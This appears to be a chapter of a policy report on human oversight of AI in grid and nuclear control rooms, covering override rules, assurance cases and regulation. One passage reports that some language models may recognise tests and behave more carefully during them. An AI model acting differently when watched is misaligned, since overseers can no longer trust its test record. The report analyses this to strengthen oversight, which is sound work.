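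TenneT's operators have not faced a comparable test. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four needed no help. Their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. Three then used the tool freely and reported almost no workload. They sometimes skipped the drawing that shows the exact switching actions because they already knew them. Skipping it is reasonable for an expert, but that is also when a wrong action would be easiest to miss. The study included no bad recommendations, so it shows that operators can use the tool but doesn't test whether they can catch its mistakes.

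A warning about AI errors helps somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a laboratory sorting task in which people who received wrong advice made errors in 32 to 35 per cent of those cases, compared with 4 per cent for people working unaided. In the second phase, the error rate on the same kind of case was 24 per cent for people who had been told nothing about AI errors, 15 per cent for those who had been informed and 6 per cent for those who had never had AI help. Operators may therefore keep making some of a faulty adviser's errors after the control room switches it off.

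Too many alarms can overwhelm an operator. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, name a critical alarm lost among many others as one cause of human error. Their display ranks several possible causes and shows the evidence for each. It also flags instruments that may be faulty and estimates the time left before the reactor trips. This gives an operator more grounds to question the diagnosis than a single answer would, but the paper describes the display's design and does not report a trial with operators.

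Skill loss is harder to measure because it takes years and emergencies are rare. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators of advanced reactors to have long quiet periods followed by sudden heavy demands, with few chances to practise manual actions during the quiet periods. CIGRE warns that with less oversight, people may also understand less about how an AI's decisions affect the grid. If an operator used to handle 200 overloads a year and an AI took over 99 in every 100, the operator would handle only two a year, probably the most unusual ones.

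No reliable operating data yet support the claim that small reactors need fewer operators, according to *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), published by SSM, Sweden's nuclear regulator. Developers often argue that these reactors need fewer because they are simpler and more automated.

### Three Mile Island: the wrong override

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly. On 28 March 1979 the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

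Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and forced water into the reactor. Less than three minutes later, the operators shut down one pump and cut back the flow from the rest. They had seen the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and their training had stressed that they must not let the tank fill completely. No instrument showed the level in the reactor itself, where water was turning to steam. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Reading each for five seconds would have taken over eight minutes, longer than the operators took to reduce the cooling.

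About half the core melted in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They had the authority, a working control path and enough time, but they were relying on a misleading signal and had been given the wrong training. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, but their reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send plants new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

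Automation did not stop the leak either. It continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had recently arrived suspected the valve and had a second valve behind it closed. An outsider's view may have helped. Bye reports that in Halden's experiments the shift technical adviser, who was meant to give independent advice, tended to become another crew member and did not improve the crew's general performance. The adviser seemed to have a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room.

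### When a person should be able to overrule the machine

An override prevents some mistakes and causes others. It reduces the expected loss only if

e c L > (1 − e) r M

Here e is the share of the machine's actions that are wrong, c is the chance that a person catches a wrong action, L is the loss that catching it prevents, r is the chance that the person blocks a correct action, and M is the loss from blocking it.

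An AI that recommends generator dispatch might be wrong 2 per cent of the time. If an operator catches 60 per cent of the errors, each of which would cost 100,000 dollars, the override saves an average of 1,200 dollars per recommendation. If the operator also rejects 5 per cent of good recommendations, at 1,000 dollars each, the override costs an average of 49 dollars per recommendation, so it is well worth having.

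Now suppose one in ten emergency cooling starts is unnecessary and costs a million dollars, and operators recognise 80 per cent of these false starts. The left side is 80,000 dollars. If operators wrongly stop needed cooling only 1 per cent of the time, and a damaged core costs a billion dollars, roughly the cost of the Three Mile Island cleanup, the right side is 9 million dollars, so an unrestricted right to stop the cooling does far more harm than good.

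An override should be easier to use for starting a safety action than for stopping one. Any licensed operator should be able to trip a reactor or start its cooling at once. Stopping the cooling should require a second person's agreement and specific readings, such as proof that the water is well below its boiling point. Emergency procedures written after Three Mile Island adopted the requirement for specific readings.

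The safer action is less obvious on a grid, where disconnecting customers can relieve an overloaded line but worsen high voltage, so engineers can test a few overrides in advance, such as holding the last good dispatch or returning to conventional software. Nobody should be able to delay a relay that is clearing a short circuit.

Some developers want to remove people from more decisions. Commenting on the NRC's AI plan in 2022, Ian Davis of the reactor company X-energy predicted a conflict over whether to trust the human or the AI more, and asked for ways to measure the reliability of both. The NRC replied in its *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix* that it would consider trustworthiness when it developed its framework. Davis is right that human judgement needs measuring too. But even when an operator and an AI are each right 99 per cent of the time, combining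 them can still be worthwhile if they make different mistakes. Automation bias reduces this benefit because the operator starts to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### How an attacker or insider could misuse an override

An override gives power to whoever controls it. In Ukraine in 2015, intruders opened breakers through the operators' own controls. An insider could use a legitimate bypass to disable a safety filter, or switch off an AI that is working correctly when the grid most depends on it.

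An attacker may also trick an honest operator into doing the damage. False readings could make a correct AI look wrong, and repeated false alarms could convince staff to leave a protective function switched off. Phone orders, which grid operators still use to direct some switching, are another weak point. Staff normally repeat an instruction back to the caller, which catches a misheard number but does not prove who is calling. Because software can now imitate a voice, the operator needs another check, such as calling back on a known number.

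Requiring two people for every override would hinder an insider but could also delay a response needed within minutes. A better rule is to let one person take actions that engineers have already judged safe, and to require two for anything that removes protection. A bypass should expire after a set time and trigger an alarm that the person using it cannot silence. Its use should be recorded where neither the AI nor control room staff can edit the record. The override's log-in also needs protection, because an intruder who locks operators out can defeat the override without touching the AI.

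### Who has the authority to act

US grid rules already give people authority that a cautious company might otherwise hesitate to use. NERC's standards require staff in real-time operating posts to hold its certificate. Transmission operators must act, or instruct others to act, to keep their area reliable. Generators and local distributors must obey unless an instruction is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. Reliability coordinators have the final say over reliability, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Following bad AI advice does not change an operator's duties.

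Reactor rules are stricter about who may operate equipment. Under section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, only licensed operators, or trainees they supervise, may manipulate the controls, meaning equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or chain reaction. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. Anyone using other equipment that could change the power needs that operator's knowledge and consent. A grid operator can therefore ask a plant to reduce its output but cannot simply turn it down remotely. The same section lets staff depart from their licence conditions in an emergency, with a senior operator's approval, if public safety immediately requires it.

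In 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactor designs. It separates plants that need operators to help control an accident from plants that don't, and Morrow and Hughes Green explain that this classification determines how much human-factors work an applicant must do. The distinction is sensible, provided that a plant can do without operators because of physics and tested equipment rather than because of the AI under review.

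The NRC has proposed separate rules for microreactors, Part 57. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* says the commission asked for comments by 15 June 2026 on remote and autonomous operation. The commission also planned to revise Part 55, which covers operators' licences, according to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). On 1 July the NRC (2026) proposed a broad package covering reactors from design to decommissioning. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the package removes "unnecessary conservatism", and reports possible savings of up to $1.86 billion. These proposals do not change anyone's duties until the commission adopts them.

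### Practising without the AI

Existing rules require operators to practise, but not specifically to practise taking over from an AI. NERC's standards require yearly training in restoring the grid after a blackout, and each reliability coordinator must run two restoration drills a year. Reactor operators take an operating test every year and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. An operator could meet the shift requirement by watching an AI run the plant, without ever adjusting the controls.

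Utilities can fill this gap by scheduling time with the AI switched off, on days when the grid has plenty of spare capacity. If five crews each worked one 12-hour shift a month without the AI, it would be off for 60 hours, or about 8 per cent of the time. If this added 2,000 dollars an hour to operating costs, the total would be 120,000 dollars a month. These shifts would also test the fallback software. Field staff need practice too, since Ukraine's recovery in 2015 depended on them.

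Drills in which operators know the AI is off test their manual skill but not whether they would notice bad advice. Simulator drills should also include an AI that gives a long run of good advice and then one plausible bad recommendation, and an AI that stops without warning. Trainers can time how long each crew takes to notice, understand, decide and act. If crews typically need 12 minutes, the utility cannot count on human override for a failure that leaves them 10 minutes.

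## Testing, approval and law

At a nuclear plant, the regulator may have to approve an AI system before the plant can use it. On the grid, the owner usually decides alone, within security rules that mostly predate modern AI. In both cases, the approval should cover one particular use, because a model that is safe for advising operators may be unsafe when it controls a breaker.

### An assurance case for one battery

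An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a utility wants a learned controller to run a 40-megawatt battery beside a substation. Its engineers first state the use, which is to set the battery's output every five minutes while the surrounding lines are in their normal arrangement. After storm damage, or while operators are restoring power, the utility's old controller takes over and follows a fixed timetable. With this limit, the engineers don't have to show that the AI can cope with a blackout.

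Next they list what could go wrong, what would prevent harm, and how they know.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The battery overloads a nearby line | A safety filter blocks the command | Tests in which a simple program replaces the AI and always requests the most dangerous output |
| The battery is empty at the evening peak | The controller holds back enough energy from 16:00 | Replay of three years of records |
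| Someone falsifies a price or meter reading | The filter reads a protected meter, and software compares two price feeds | Tests with altered inputs |
| The control link fails | The battery reduces its output to zero over ten minutes | Engineers unplug the link on site |
| The vendor changes the model | No update takes effect until the utility has tested it | The contract, and a daily check of the installed version |

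The claims about the filter and the control link are the strongest part of the case because they do not depend on the AI behaving well, and engineers can test this simple equipment against anything the AI might request.

The utility then gives the AI authority in stages and sets the conditions for each step in advance.

| Stage | AI's authority | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old records | None | The filter catches every unsafe request |
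| 90-day trial beside the old controller | None, but engineers record what it would have done | The filter would have corrected fewer than 1 request in 1,000 |
| One summer and one winter of limited control | 4 of the 40 megawatts | The same correction rate, and operators can stop the AI in every drill |
| Full control | 40 megawatts, within the filter's limits | None, but monitoring continues |

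*Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a September 2025 report from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes a similar route for power plants. A system intended to be autonomous can start by making recommendations while the plant runs as before. It can then take on more work under supervision, and eventually run alone if it does well. The agency wants the plant to document this plan and specify how it will measure performance at each step.

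The weakness of a trial without control is that the AI's requests have no effect. Suppose the AI asks to empty the battery at 15:00, but the timetable keeps it full. At 18:00 the AI makes its next request with a full battery, which it would not have had if its first request had been carried out. Engineers can simulate the missing history, but only the limited-control stage tests how the AI handles the results of its own decisions.

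The utility also has to state in the case when it will withdraw the AI. Here, the timetable takes over automatically if the filter corrects more than 1% of requests over a day, or if an important reading is missing for ten minutes. The permission also lapses if a new solar farm connects nearby, since the line flows will no longer resemble those in the tests. Somebody outside the project team should decide whether to restore the AI, because the team has an interest in its success.

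### What test results leave open

The 90-day trial produces 25,920 decisions. Suppose none of them is unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe requests were p, and the decisions were independent, the chance of such a clean record in n decisions would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate of unsafe requests that would give the controller less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect trial. Those are rates above roughly 3/n, where n is the number of decisions in the trial, or 1 in 8,640 here. The controller makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a perfect trial is still compatible with about 12 unsafe requests a year. The real evidence is weaker, because decisions five minutes apart are made in much the same weather and so are far from independent.

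A trial also shows little about conditions that did not occur during it. The IAEA report points out that engineers usually draw validation data from the same records as the training data, so a good score may not carry over to rare events that are missing from both. It suggests setting operating limits, so that if validation shows the AI is unreliable in some range, the system can block its use there or tell operators to take over.

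*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), concludes that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot provide "any significant assurance" of their safety. It also concludes that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. The battery calculation is consistent with this because it gives a failure rate only for conditions like those in the trial, and nobody knows how much of the AI's future operation will take place in such conditions.

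Retraining weakens the evidence further, because the test record comes from the old version. If the utility retrains its battery controller every 30 days, each version makes only 8,640 decisions, and a flawless month rules out only failure rates above 1 in 2,880. A locked model, which does not change in service, keeps its test record but loses accuracy as the grid changes. A reasonable compromise is to lock the model between scheduled retrainings and repeat a fixed set of tests and a short trial before each new version takes control.

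Some language models are also harder to assess because they may behave differently when they recognise tests. Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 noted that newer models are better at recognising them. Passing 3,000 tests would normally rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000. But an agent may have recognised some of the tests and been more careful as a result, and engineers usually cannot tell which ones. If it recognised 2,700, only the other 300 reflect its ordinary behaviour, and they rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100.

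A trial beside the existing system makes a test harder to recognise, because the agent receives the same live data as it would in service. An agent that can check whether its commands took effect might still realise it is being tested. The case for approving such agents should rest mainly on what they have permission to do, and only secondarily on their test results. The battery controller is a much simpler model with no evident way to recognise a test, but it can still perform badly in a freeze after doing well in a trial.

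### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The joint guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published in December 2025, is the most detailed official advice so far on AI in operational technology (OT). It sets out four principles.

| Principle | What owners should do |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how AI can fail, train staff to check its output by other means, and settle who is responsible for what |
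| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Ask whether AI is the best tool, protect plant data, and question vendors |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Involve senior leaders, audit the system, and test it away from the live plant first |
| Embed safety and security practices | Monitor the AI, keep people involved in important decisions, and plan for its failure |

The second principle includes a fictional example of how an owner might justify a purchase. A company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and limits data collection to 80 per cent of the network's capacity. The agencies also want owners to consider whether an established tool would meet the need before trying a more complicated one. Under the third principle, testing moves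 from rough simulations to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to the live plant.

The guidance warns most firmly against using language models for safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information. This still allows a model to search manuals or draft a report, as long as a person makes any safety decision that follows.

The agencies advise limiting AI's active control without a person in the loop partly because AI may respond too slowly for some industrial processes. They give no numbers for the thresholds at which a plant should return to non-AI systems. The battery's threshold of 1 correction in 100 would satisfy the guidance, but so might 1 in 10, and an owner under pressure to show savings could choose the looser one.

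All of this is voluntary guidance, and the document states that it imposes no requirements. It also says that most international AI standards suit office IT better than industrial equipment, and that AI may not meet the safety certification some plants need. An owner who follows every recommendation could therefore still lack a recognised standard to test against.

### How nuclear regulators scale their scrutiny

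The joint paper by the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI decides for itself. Its two columns for autonomy correspond to levels 1–2 and 3–4 of the NRC's delegation scale.

| If the AI fails | A person decides, with the AI's help | The AI decides, supervised or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1: most freedom to deploy | Region 2: the plant must maintain the model carefully and has less time to correct it |
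| Possibly a significant effect | Region 3: people must check every output thoroughly, as when AI helps to design a safety system | Region 4: the AI has to work, or sturdier equipment has to contain its failure, as with AI-optimised reactor control |

A system can be more dangerous than its region suggests. In the regulators' example, AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each turbine trip can cause a reactor trip. The protection system should handle these trips, but good practice is to avoid triggering it unnecessarily.

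Higher risk can also be acceptable if the alternative is worse. The paper considers a machine that handles hazardous material inside a sealed glove box, a job that would otherwise expose workers to radiation. The AI might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower dose to staff. An assessor should therefore compare the AI with the way people do the job now, which has its own risks.

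No specific standard for AI control-room advisers existed when the regulators wrote. They would expect the plant to find the closest existing standards, such as those for control rooms and safety software, identify the gaps, and deal with the remaining risk. One remedy is to limit the AI's outputs with conventional equipment, as the battery's safety filter does. The regulators also warn that AI may needlessly complicate a simple system, in which case the plant should not use it.

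The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and one country's approval of a system does not bind the others. According to the paper, no agreed AI standards for the nuclear industry were expected in the near future.

The IAEA report, which does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states either, says that a sensor once used only for routine monitoring may need a higher safety classification if an AI important to safety starts to rely on it. In safety-critical uses, plants usually prefer a model that people can understand to a slightly more accurate one that they cannot. The report also advises plants to talk to their regulator early, even if the AI would not change the terms of their licence.

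In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency used a "regulatory sandbox" to work through mock safety, security and environmental cases for two AI applications. The resulting report recommended introducing AI gradually and explaining how its benefits compare with those of existing technology.

In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification. Under section 50.59, for example, a plant can make many changes without prior NRC approval, but it needs a licence amendment for some, including any that would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions. Since nobody can yet calculate an AI's failure probability, a plant will find it hard to show that the increase is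 minimal unless other equipment constrains what the AI can do.

By September 2026, the NRC was also working with French and German organisations on a framework for regulators' use of language processing in oversight, for example to sort reports of events at nuclear plants. The licensing changes the NRC proposed in 2026, including those on remote and autonomous microreactors, could affect reactor control more directly if it adopts them.

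### NERC's security standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the main binding security rules for the North American high-voltage grid. They divide computer systems into low, medium and high impact, with much heavier duties for the upper two groups. NERC filed the first of the current set with FERC in August 2006, according to *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. According to a post on Energy Central, an industry website, the standards contain nothing for or against AI because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important.

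These standards apply to an AI tool through the equipment it runs on. NERC's definition covers programmable electronic devices whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A learned controller that adjusts the output of large generators would meet that test. A program that forecasts next week's demand probably would not, although a bad forecast could also cause trouble.

CIP-010 requires utilities to record the approved software on covered systems and control changes to it. But a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing anything in that record, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026). For example, a control-room assistant might still be listed as version 4.2 after the vendor replaces its underlying model. Utilities could close this gap by also recording the tool's model version, standing instructions and data sources.

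Cloud services fit the standards even less well, because the standards assume that a utility can list its devices and guard the edge of its network, whereas a cloud provider may move a model from one server to another without telling anyone. Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* argues that most cloud use by medium- and high-impact systems is impossible today, because providers cannot supply evidence for the more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements that apply. It considers cloud use possible for low-impact control centres and for software that handles sensitive information about higher-impact systems. In *Grid Transformation*, Mejia points to specific requirements for that information in CIP-011 and CIP-004.

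A large utility can therefore put its documents into a cloud assistant more easily than it can let cloud AI operate breakers. This is sensible, though the standards were not written with AI in mind. It also has a security drawback. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update*, notes that some security tools that run on a utility's own computers are becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud versions. Folkerth is on the team drafting new cloud rules but was giving personal views.

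That team first tried to fit cloud services into the existing standards but gave up in August 2025 because the standards would have needed too many changes. It now proposes a parallel "100-series". Utilities could keep using the old standards for systems with no cloud component but would have to use the new ones for the rest. The new standards would set objectives, such as giving access only to people who need it, and each utility would write a security plan explaining how it meets them. Morgan Lewis expects this to make new technology easier to adopt but compliance harder to prove, since much of the evidence would belong to the cloud provider. A utility's contract with its provider would matter more than it does now.

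Folkerth reports that companies commenting on the plan mostly supported it, though some wanted field trials before final approval and a date for retiring the old standards. Buchanan's NERC presentation *CIP Roadmap* (2026) lists 21 August 2026 as the end of an informal comment period on the drafts. In August 2026 the 100-series was still unapproved and imposed no duties, according to HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026). The target for finishing the project is the end of 2027.

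In the survey behind NERC's roadmap, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks, while supply-chain attacks ranked first and attacks on cloud services eighth. Buchanan reports that the scores were close together and that 43 of the 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the exact order means little. The categories also overlap, since an attack through an AI vendor would be a supply-chain attack too.

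Gaps in coverage may be a bigger problem than the ranking. The American Public Power Association quotes the roadmap's warning that a growing share of operational technology falls outside the medium- and high-impact rules, including equipment at some newly registered solar, wind and battery sites. Owners already give software the most freedom at such sites, so the lightest security rules may apply to some of the AI that has the most authority.

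### The EU AI Act and Montana's law

The European Union's AI Act (2024), which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. AI that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably qualify, but AI that chooses the cheapest dispatch might not, even though a mistake could overload a line. The Act's general definition of a safety component is wider and includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, so borderline cases will need interpretation.

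The introductory text also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. This lets defenders update their tools quickly, but the distinction can be artificial. An anomaly detector intended only to detect intruders would be exempt even if it could isolate a controller and cause an outage, but it could lose the exemption if its maker also sold it to prevent dangerous equipment failures.

The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The system must also have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against data poisoning and adversarial inputs where relevant. Backup or fail-safe plans can provide robustness.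 A utility that uses such a system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. For electricity systems, makers can assess their own compliance without an outside body.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The delay gives makers more time to comply, but it also means that more systems may never have to comply, because they will already be on the market by the new date.

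Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. The bill as introduced would have required owners to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted text omits this duty and instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Owners need not develop the policy until after they deploy the system, when its design is hardest to change.

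### What the rules require on override

| Document | Binding? | Override |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners' guidance | No | Keep people involved in critical decisions, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and plan how to bypass the AI |
| Three nuclear regulators' paper | No | Consider how a person takes control, and when and how the AI gets it back |
| IAEA report | No | Keep human control over critical decisions, with a manual or automatic backup |
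| NERC's CIP standards | Yes | No override duty specific to AI, though they protect access to important controls |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | People must be able to intervene or stop the system safely |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | No shutdown duty, only a risk management policy |

Operators' authority over the grid and reactors comes from other rules, which apply whether or not operators use AI. Of the binding laws in the table, only the AI Act requires a way to stop the AI. Its wording suits a reactor better than a grid, which has no single safe state, so makers will have to define a safe state for each use. None of these documents sets a maximum time for people to take over or requires utilities to measure how long their crews need to do so.

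### Should the rules be stricter?

The best argument for stricter rules is that an AI's owner may not pay for all the damage it causes. Suppose an AI saves a utility 200,000 dollars a year but adds a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a blackout that would cost the public 500 million dollars. The expected public loss is 500,000 dollars a year. If the utility would pay only 10 million dollars of the damage, its own expected loss is 10,000 dollars a year, so even with voluntary guidance it has good reason to buy a system that leaves everyone else worse off.

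Rules could also help small utilities, because a law requiring vendors to provide test results would give a rural cooperative the same evidence as a national company. Rules could also improve reporting. RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026) notes that NERC received only one report of a qualifying cybersecurity incident under its reporting standard in 2025. An ordinary AI fault would not qualify, so regulators may know little about how often such faults happen.

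Opponents can point to the CIP standards, which made sense for equipment that utilities owned but now keep some utilities from using better security tools. A NERC white paper on field testing lists the risk of penalties among the pressures on utilities considering new technology. Compliance also costs proportionally more for small owners. If an assurance case costs 300,000 dollars, a company with 50 identical batteries pays 6,000 dollars per battery. A cooperative with one battery would pay the full amount, so it may keep an older controller that performs worse. Speakers at a 2026 workshop on the CIP standards also warned that meeting a rule does not guarantee safety.

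These objections apply more strongly to rules that prescribe a technology than to rules that require a result. A regulator could require any AI that controls more than a certain number of megawatts to have a tested way to return to non-AI control within ten minutes. It could also require owners to record every model version and report serious faults. Each utility could choose its own method, and an auditor could time the switch and check the records. A small battery would fall below the limit, but if many batteries shared a model, the regulator should add their megawatts together.
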